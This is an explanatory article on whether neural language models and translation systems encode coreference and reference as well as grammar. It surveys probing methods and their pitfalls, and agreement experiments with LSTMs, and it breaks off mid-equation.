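# Do neural language and translation models encode reference as well as grammar?

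## What separates grammatical from referential information?

Language models and neural machine translation (NMT) systems are computer programs that learn to handle language from text alone, without being given rules of grammar or a list of the people in a story. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program predicts text well, and since the mid-2010s researchers have examined those numbers to find out what kinds of information they hold. They found grammatical information, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, early and often. Referential information, such as which of two women a later "she" refers to, has been harder to find and harder to test for. A common summary of the field is "grammar yes, reference no". Checking that summary requires distinguishing the two kinds of information, and the boundary between them is less clear than the summary suggests.

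### What the systems compute

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "of". Training adjusts the model, over an enormous body of text, to give a higher probability to the word that actually followed. To produce text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and predicts again. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chatbots receive further training on questions and instructions, but they still answer by predicting one token after another.

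An NMT system is trained on pairs of source sentences and their translations. Its encoder converts the source sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and its decoder generates the translation word by word from those vectors and the words it has already produced. Training raises the probability of the correct translation given the source, $P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Jurafsky and Martin point out that most such systems translate each sentence on its own. This can cause errors with pronouns, because the noun needed to interpret a pronoun is often in the previous sentence. Their coreference chapter gives an example from an article in the newspaper *El País* about a female professor. The article contained the Spanish for "'I love knowledge', says", with no subject pronoun, since Spanish can leave it out. English needs one, and the system incorrectly supplied "he".

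Between input and output, both kinds of system compute hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that the network holds for a word or sentence at a given layer. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has from a dozen to about a hundred layers or more, and each layer recomputes every word's vector using other words. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about a pond and one about a loan. Engineers don't decide what each number in the vector stands for, so finding out what a hidden state contains takes an experiment.

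Attention is the operation that carries information from one word's vector to another's. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use for teaching, the new vector for word *i* is a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including its own:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are similar, and the weights for each word add up to one. A real transformer first multiplies each vector by learned matrices, so that training can determine which similarities count, and runs several such operations in parallel. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to NMT. Earlier encoders compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues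 kept one vector per source word, and their decoder computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it produced. One of their examples is the translation of "the man" as "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the choice depends on the noun that follows, so the decoder has to use "man" to translate "the".

A left-to-right language model computes a word's hidden state from that word and the words before it. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector also reflects the words after it. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word is "wide", "it" refers to the road. A language model computes its hidden state at "it" before processing the last word, so that state should represent both the chicken and the road as possible referents. The encoder's vector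 for "it" can also use the last word. When a language model's vector for a pronoun doesn't favor one candidate, the cause may be that the text up to that point doesn't determine the referent.

### A pronoun with two candidates

Consider a text of two sentences: "Maria visited Elena in the hospital. She had brought flowers."

"Maria", "Elena" and "She" are mentions, which are words or phrases that pick out an entity (a person, thing or event). Most readers take "She" to be Maria. On that reading, "Maria" is the antecedent of "She", the earlier mention from which the pronoun takes its interpretation. This dependence is called anaphora. "Maria" and "She" also corefer, meaning they refer to the same entity, and all the mentions of Maria in the text form a coreference chain. "Elena" is a distractor, a mention of somebody else that a reader or program might choose by mistake.

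Agreement is the grammatical matching of features such as number or gender between words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb "are" has to match its subject, "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. Agreement also constrains pronouns: "she" ordinarily needs an antecedent that is singular and female. If Maria had visited Pavel, agreement would have identified her as the antecedent. But she visited Elena, so both people are singular and female, and agreement can't determine which of them "she" refers to.

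If the second sentence becomes "She had broken her leg," most readers switch to Elena. The pronoun's form, position, number and gender are unchanged, but readers know that hospital visitors bring flowers and patients have broken legs. Any system that gets both versions right must be using something besides agreement.

World knowledge is only one of the things that can tip the balance. Jurafsky and Martin list several others:

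- Grammatical role. Suppose one sentence has Billy Bones going to a bar with Jim Hawkins, and in the next "he" orders rum. Readers prefer the subject, Billy Bones. Swap the two names and they prefer Jim.
- The verb. After "John telephoned Bill", the sentence "He lost the laptop" is usually about John; after "John criticized Bill", it is usually about Bill. Linguists call this implicit causality: some verbs suggest that the cause of the event lies with the subject, others that it lies with the object.
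- Recency. People and things from the last sentence or two are likelier antecedents than those from further back.

Context can override these preferences, and some require more understanding than others. A program could favour subjects or recent nouns without representing any person, so a correct answer on a same-gender pronoun is weaker evidence than it seems unless the experimenter has also controlled for position.

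Grammatical and referential information overlap in other ways too. Syntax can rule out a referent even when agreement allows it. In "Janet bought her a bottle of fish sauce", "her" matches "Janet" in every feature but cannot refer to Janet, because English would require "herself". Agreement also sometimes depends on meaning. "They" can refer back to a singular noun such as "IBM", and a reader who does not know whether Maryam is a woman's name cannot apply gender agreement to it. The cleanest test of referential information therefore uses a sentence in which two candidates agree equally well with the pronoun and syntax allows both.

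Such cases are hard to test from a language model's output alone. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020) builds on an earlier experiment in which people continued fragments like "Kate accused Bill because ...". That experiment gave each of 305 verbs a score between 100, if all valid continuations were about the subject, and −100, if all were about the object. With a fragment like "Sally feared Bob because", a researcher can measure a model's preference by comparing the probabilities of "she" and "he". In "Fred feared Bob because he", the pronoun is the same whichever man it refers to, so its probability does not show which one the model prefers. For same-gender pairs, the study therefore used the model's hidden states to measure how similar the pronoun's vector was to each name's vector.

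### Three meanings of "referential information"

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different things, and a result about one of them may say little about the others.

The least demanding kind of referential information is coreference, or which mentions refer to the same person or thing. A system has this information if it puts "Maria" and "She" in one chain and leaves "Elena" out. Coreference is convenient to test because it is a relation between pieces of text that annotators can mark by hand.

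A more demanding kind of referential information is a record of each entity and its current state. Suppose the text continues, "Elena went home on Friday. Maria drove her." A reader now places Elena at home. Linguists call the mental model that the reader builds up step by step a discourse model. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the first mention of an entity creates a representation, later mentions access it, and the model also holds the entity's properties and its relations to others. Linking mentions does not require such a record. The mention-pair classifier, one of the oldest designs for coreference software, takes two mentions at a time and outputs the probability that they corefer. It may correctly link "her" to Elena, but it cannot determine where she is because it has no representation of Elena in which to record her location.

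Philosophers usually treat reference as a relation between representations, such as names, and objects or properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes it. The name "Barack Obama", for example, refers to a particular man. Computational linguists have mostly set this relation aside. In their usage, Jurafsky and Martin note, a mention refers to an entity in the discourse model, and a further step called entity linking connects that entity to a real-world individual. In practice, even entity linking usually ends at a database entry, often a Wikipedia page.

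A pronoun can depend on an earlier phrase without referring to anyone in the world. In "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora*, "he" depends on "every male lawyer" but does not refer to any particular man. The same entry discusses a pair of sentences that goes back to the philosopher Peter Geach: "Hob thinks a witch blighted Bob's mare. Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow." "She" clearly depends on "a witch", although there are no witches. The anaphoric links can also stay the same while the people referred to change. If two newspapers printed the sentences about Maria and Elena word for word, each about a different pair of women, the coreference chains would be identical, so a test that examined only the chains could not detect the difference.

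Most probing studies, which look for information in a model's hidden states, measure coreference or the model's record of an entity. Very few test a relation to the world, which is the subject of the separate debate about symbol grounding. Some conclusions are worded more broadly than this. *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020) uses the phrase "truly referential information" in its published abstract and explains it as capturing the fact that people use language to refer to entities in the world. Its experiments tested whether pronouns were matched with the right mentions. Such evidence can support a claim about coreference, but a claim about the world needs a further argument.

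### Two expectations about learning from text

A system trained on text can be expected to pick up grammar first, because agreement leaves traces in the words. Every time "keys" is followed by "are", the text shows the correct form, and training penalizes a model that had put its probability on "is". The pattern recurs across millions of sentences with different nouns and verbs. Sorodoc and colleagues argue more generally that grammatical form is easier to induce from patterns of co-occurrence, while the fact that language refers to entities "is not obvious from language alone".

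Coreference leaves no such mark. The word "She" looks the same whether it refers to Maria or Elena, and ordinary text never states which. Counting which words occur together doesn't help much either. That method works well for word meanings, because a learner who sees "difficult" in the same contexts as "hard" (steep hills, decisions) can infer that the two mean something similar. But this particular Elena appears in only one text, whereas "difficult" appears in countless texts. A model must therefore infer whatever it represents about her as it processes that text, from a few sentences and patterns it learned from texts about other people.

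The opposite expectation, that a model could acquire some referential information without anyone labelling pronouns, is based on the training task. Sorodoc and colleagues illustrate it with a passage about a woman named Yeping Wang, born in Shanghai in 1926, which continues "She studied in Shanghai Foreign Language College, and started working in 1949". If "She" is Yeping Wang, words about studying and working become more likely than other kinds of words. A model that resolves the pronoun will on average predict the continuation better, and training rewards better prediction. Context also helps, because what a text says about one person tends to be coherent and to differ from what it says about the next.

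Between 2017 and 2019, several groups gave language models an added component that used information about entities or coreference, and the models then predicted text better. This confirms that the information is useful for prediction. It also suggests that the unaided models had not extracted all of it, which supports the pessimistic view.

Training rewards a model for encoding reference only where simpler strategies give worse predictions, so the strength of the reward depends on how often those strategies fail. Pronouns usually refer to something in the last sentence or two, so choosing the nearest mention that agrees with the pronoun will often be right. A model can also rely on stereotypes instead of reference. If it has often seen "The professor said that he", it may learn to predict "he" after professors.

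Translation rewards tracking reference even less consistently. A French version of "She had brought flowers" begins with "Elle" whether the visitor or the patient brought them, so a system can translate the sentence perfectly without determining which woman is meant. Reference matters when the translation depends on it, as when English "it" must become "il" or "elle" according to the gender of the French noun it stands for. Even then, a system that processes one sentence at a time may not have the noun in its input.

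The two expectations can both be partly right, since one concerns how easy the information is to find and the other whether finding it helps prediction. But they predict different results on texts like the one about Maria and Elena. A model that has learned only agreement has no basis for preferring either woman, and should do no better than guessing once position is controlled for. If the model has also learned something about who is who, it should do better than that, though perhaps not by much. Sorodoc and colleagues expected to find grammar without reference, and were surprised to find some of both.

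## How does a probe test what a model encodes, and when does it mislead?

Two language models may write the same sentences even if one has learned only agreement and the other also tracks who the words refer to, so researchers look for the difference in their hidden states. They usually use a probe, a small model that learns to predict some property from the hidden states of a larger model, which stays unchanged. A probe's score is easy to get but harder to interpret, because a high score can come from what the probe learned in its own training or from a shortcut in the data, and a low score can come from a badly chosen probe.

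### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states record that a noun is singular or plural. The experiment goes like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the experiment alters its internal numbers.
2. Run sentences through it and save the hidden state of each noun at a chosen layer.
3. Label each noun as singular or plural, by hand or from an annotated corpus.
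4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone.
5. Test the classifier on nouns from new sentences, and compare its accuracy with baselines.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. Given a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A non-linear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more layers between $h$ and the scores, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

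Coreference is a relation between two mentions, so a probe for it needs both their vectors. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, describe a common design called edge probing, which joins the two vectors end to end and classifies the pair. Given "keys" and "are", for example, a grammatical edge probe should answer that the first is the subject of the second. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a bilinear probe to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. Leaving out a constant, it gives candidate $j$ for word $i$ the score

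$$s_{ij} = h_j^\top A\, h_i$$

and applies softmax across the candidates. A pronoun probe can work the same way, with the pronoun as $h_i$ and the earlier mentions as candidates. The multiplication matters. A purely linear probe on two joined vectors would add a score for the pronoun to a score for the candidate, and would therefore rank the candidates in the same order whichever pronoun it was given.

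Whether a probe's score is high depends on what it is compared with, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates with a probe that scores 87.8. One baseline always guesses the most common label. In the named-entity data (people, places, organisations) used in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), that guess is right 86.1% of the time, so the probe's 93.5% is less impressive than it seems. Another baseline is the same probe trained on word vectors that ignore context. Human performance, or that of a system built for the task, indicates how high a score is possible.

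### Control tasks and selectivity

A hidden state for "table" usually identifies the word, so a probe trained on a hundred examples of "table" labelled "noun" can memorise the pairing. It can then score well on new sentences even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a category.

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. They took the labels of a real task and assigned one at random to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence where it appears. The only way to do well is to recognise the word and remember its label. They then defined

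$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, on two tasks: naming each word's part of speech (45 labels) and finding the word it depends on grammatically.

| Probe | Task | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
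| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Dependency | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | Dependency | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large MLP was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe but learned far more of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

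Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identities are easier to read from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper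 questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. I think this objection is only partly right. Hidden states do carry word identity, which a control task requires, but the probe must still memorise each word's arbitrary label.

The standard control tests whether a probe succeeds by memorising words, but a coreference probe is more likely to use position or agreement as a shortcut. "She" has different antecedents in different texts, so memorising words gives a probe little help in finding the right one. Belinkov notes that the control suits properties of single words and is less straightforward to extend beyond them.

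### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes for a probe to reach its score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also account for the bits needed to convey it.

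Their online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. Call the portions $B_1, \dots, B_S$, and let $q_s$ be the probe trained on the first $s$ of them. With $K$ possible labels and $n_1$ labels in the first portion, the total length is

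$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

A probe that predicts well after a few examples yields a shorter code than one that needs most of the data, even if their final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov got similar results with a second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

On ELMo's layer 0, which holds word vectors before any context enters, an MLP probe scored higher on random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better. Code length, where shorter is better, correctly favors the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones.

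Voita and Titov also tested coreference by training an edge probe to predict whether two mentions referred to the same entity. They compared ELMo's first contextual layer with layer 0 and with a version of ELMo whose weights above layer 0 were random.

| Task | Hidden states | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Layer 0 | 91.3 | 462 |
| Part of speech | Untrained layer 1 | 95.7 | 294 |
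| Part of speech | Trained layer 1 | 97.8 | 192 |
| Coreference | Layer 0 | 89.9 | 60 |
| Coreference | Untrained layer 1 | 90.7 | 65 |
| Coreference | Trained layer 1 | 92.9 | 51 |

Compared with layer 0, the trained layer shortens the part-of-speech code by 58% but the coreference code by only 15%. Coreference had at least as much room for improvement, since its code at layer 0 was about 0.29 bits per example, against 0.22 for parts of speech. ELMo's use of context therefore made grammar much easier to extract and coreference only a little easier. Even that small gain may not reflect information about reference. In one test example, number agreement already favours linking "the followers" to "they".

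Edge probing found a similar contrast in BERT, a later language model that reads context on both sides of a word. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Transparent AI* that BERT's gains over context-free vectors were larger on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones.

### Rules and untrained networks as baselines

Suppose a probe finds the right antecedent for 75 pronouns out of 100, and choosing the nearest mention that agrees in number and gender gives the right answer for 70. The probe might have followed that rule on those 70 and guessed five of the other 30 correctly by luck. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this happened, so a researcher needs to run the rule as a baseline and then score the probe separately on the pronouns where the rule fails, since a probe that only reproduces the rule gets all of those wrong.

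Another remedy is to build the shortcut into the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying a state into another run would recover a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pronoun study could do the same by shuffling labels among pronouns whose antecedents are equally far away.

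Probing an untrained network tests a different possibility, that the architecture preserves the information without training. Random weights still mix neighbouring words together, and much of the words' identity remains recoverable. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-free vectors through an untrained network, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 97.2% from trained ELMo. The gap was much larger for dependencies, with about 80% accuracy from the untrained network and nearly 90% from trained ELMo. For a pronoun probe, comparing accuracy on the trained and untrained networks is therefore more informative than comparing accuracy on the trained network with chance.

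### Information that the model does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a model encodes information, not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the model's hidden states.

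Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses information about a property by removing that information, a method they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's final hidden states, erased the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label, then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

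| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest-label guess (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because in this setting it could see them. Removing part-of-speech information seriously damaged its predictions, but removing information about where phrases start did no damage, even though a probe could read it easily. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

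"Unused" here means unused after the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removing them from the middle layers did the most harm. BERT may have stopped using the information by the final layer.

The dependency result has a different problem, which is that removing random directions did almost as much damage as removing the targeted ones. The method had erased 738 directions, nearly everything in vectors of 768 numbers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried methods that erase fewer directions. One of these, mean projection, erases one direction per label, the difference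 between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. Erasing 41 dependency directions this way lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while erasing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT therefore does use dependency information, but most of the original 87-point drop came from erasing other information.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal value from one input with the corresponding value from another, instead of erasing it, and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt, saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that state carries information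 about the landmark, and the model uses it.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model encodes the language of the text, since the landmark stays the same. To study reference, a researcher needs prompts that differ only in who did what.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a value from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original value was necessary. The two tests can give different results, because if either of two components can supply the answer, disrupting one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite cases in which a backup component took over when researchers disabled the main one, making up for about 70% of the lost effect in one study. They also stress that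 results hold only for the kinds of prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusion can also change with how researchers measure success and how they corrupt the input.

### What a failed probe means

Low probe accuracy rarely means that the information is literally missing, though researchers have often read it that way. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, start from an earlier proof that, under mild conditions, contextual representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. However, how easily a probe with limited data can extract that information varies.

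The probe may be at the wrong layer. In BERT with hidden words, Elazar and colleagues found that part-of-speech information strongly affected prediction around layer 3, although probes could read it accurately only near the top. A study that tested only one layer could have missed it.

Too little training data can produce the same result. Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very few labelled examples, a probe using BERT's long vectors did worse than predictions based only on how common each label was. The vectors contained so many numbers that the probe fitted chance patterns in the small sample.

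A probe can also be too simple. Suppose two numbers in a pronoun's vector have the same sign when the antecedent is Maria and opposite signs when it is Elena. Together they identify the antecedent, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two cases. A linear probe restricted to these numbers would therefore score at chance, while an MLP could learn the rule. Hewitt and Liang concluded from their dependency results that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo, though a more flexible probe brings back the risk of memorising.

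Finally, a probe may miss information that the model stores at a different word or punctuation mark. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on a large language model's vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, and the probes identified the sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Probing only the nouns would not have revealed that the full stop held this information. Similarly, a model might work out who "She" refers to a few words later and store the result there.

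A chance score on pronouns is therefore stronger evidence of missing information if the same kind of probe, trained on as many examples, can predict something else from the same layer, such as the gender of nouns. The evidence is also stronger if another system can learn the pronoun task from the same labelled data.

### Attention weights

Attention appears to avoid these difficulties. The model itself computes how much each word's vector draws on the others, so a researcher can check whether "She" gives its largest weight to "Maria". Some researchers have inferred coreference from these weights without training a probe, so there is no risk of a probe memorising the answers.

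But a weight indicates how much one vector contributes, not what it contributes. The vector at "Maria" might have a large weight and contribute only the feature "female". That vector may also contain information about neighbouring words, and information about Maria may reach the pronoun through the verb.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights account for a model's output. One of their models judged a film review negative and gave a high weight to "waste". When they replaced its weights with a very different set, concentrated on words such as "was", the prediction stayed the same. Across their datasets, attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance in models that carried information from word to word. The correlation was much stronger in simpler models that processed each word separately, which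 fits the idea that combining information across words is partly responsible for the weak correlation. Their experiments covered classification, question answering and natural language inference, and used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" disputed their conclusion. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply found that the artificial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. It also argued that attention can provide an explanation, even if not the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepted this point and checked its own weights by deleting the most heavily weighted sentences to see whether the prediction changed. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) goes further, arguing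 that the formal case against attention is mistaken and that the part of the attention pattern that affects the output has a causal role.

A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and which ones a researcher examines also matters. *Jevidence* (2026) learned weights for combining heads in eight models to locate the evidence behind a decision. Between 43% and 47% of the total weight was negative, so the method subtracted some heads' attention because it pointed away from the evidence. A head that links pronouns to antecedents is therefore a good candidate for activation patching, but its attention pattern alone doesn't establish that the model uses it to resolve pronouns.

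### Probes in current research

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls linear probing one of the simplest and most widely used ways to extract concepts from language models, but notes that a model need not rely on what a probe can read. Control tasks are also still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the probed property. That claim is too strong, because a selective probe can still exploit position or agreement.

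Better methods have spread slowly. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested two gentler alternatives to the older removal method and counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited the older method without mentioning either alternative. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual procedure by predicting the hidden states from linguistic features. A researcher can then leave out a group of features and see how much worse the prediction becomes. The paper acknowledges that the result is still a correlation.

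Recent models also differ in whether they use what a probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used linear methods to recover the relation between a concept and its broader category from all four models it studied. Changing the directions that encoded this relation had a fairly strong effect on the words that Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted. In Qwen3 14B the effect was often weak, even where the relation was easy to recover.

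## How well do language and translation models encode grammar?

Most of the evidence that language models learn grammar comes from tests of subject-verb agreement. The evidence for translation encoders comes mostly from probes for parts of speech, word forms and sentence structure. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and used networks much smaller than today's, but they are still the right comparison for the early findings about reference, which came from models of the same generation.

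### Agreement across intervening nouns

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the term "attractor" for a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." To choose the right verb form, a model needs some way to find the subject, which depends on sentence structure as well as word order.

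A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal memory after each, was trained to predict whether a sentence's next verb was singular or plural. The data were about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, each cut off just before a present-tense verb. The network had only 50 hidden units and trained on 9% of the examples, but it guessed wrong in 0.83% of the test cases.

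Most of those cases were easy, though. Networks that saw only the nouns were wrong less than 5% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network had an error rate of 5.4% to 6.5%, compared with at least 40% for the noun-only networks. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only networks reached 84%, far worse than guessing.

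The full network also depended heavily on small words that signal structure. In sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause intervened and 9.9% when the intervening clause began with a word such as "that". The error rate rose to 25% when the clause omitted that word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

This network had learned from examples labelled singular or plural, but a language model gets no such labels. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained a language model of the same size and checked whether it gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. It was wrong 6.78% of the time, more often than the noun-only networks, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion parameters was not much better. With a single attractor, its error rate was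 28.5%, against 32.6% for the small model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to learn agreement.

### Agreement in nonsense sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion less than two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in four languages. On the earlier test sentences, their English model did far better than the much larger Google model and came close to the network trained on labelled verbs. They credit careful tuning but do not establish which differences between the models mattered.

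Gulordava and colleagues also dealt with a weakness in the original test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, so that "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is meaningless, but the second verb must still be singular. In every test sentence, at least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

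| Language | Commoner form, nonsense (%) | LSTM limited to five words, nonsense (%) | Full LSTM, original (%) | Full LSTM, nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 54.1 | 78.0 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| English | 42.5 | 58.2 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 63.1 | 77.5 | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 54.0 | 85.7 | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two or three points above the model.

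The English average is harder to interpret because it comes from just 41 original sentences, of two types whose results moved in opposite directions. For subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause, accuracy fell from 89.6% on real sentences to 68.7% on nonsense. For agreement between two verbs joined by a conjunction, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the replacements happened to remove some ambiguous words. In Italian, accuracy across an embedded clause barely changed (93.3% and 92.5%). The English model had apparently relied on meaning for some of its success. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English puts less pressure on a model to track structure, since it has few grammatical endings and many words that can be either nouns or verbs.

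In all four languages, models that predicted text better tended to be more accurate on agreement, as expected if ordinary training rewards a model for learning agreement. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, concludes that word prediction alone can teach a network "a substantial amount" about long-distance agreement and categories such as the subject. That wording seems right for models that still got about a fifth of the English sentences wrong.

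### How the network carries number to the verb

Two groups then looked inside the English model. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, switched off each of its 1,300 hidden units in turn and tested the model on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Two units mattered far more than the rest. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. So unit 988 carried the subject's number across the attractor when the subject was singular, and unit 776 did so when it was plural.

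The design of an LSTM makes this possible. Each unit has a memory value $C_t$, which it updates at every word:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

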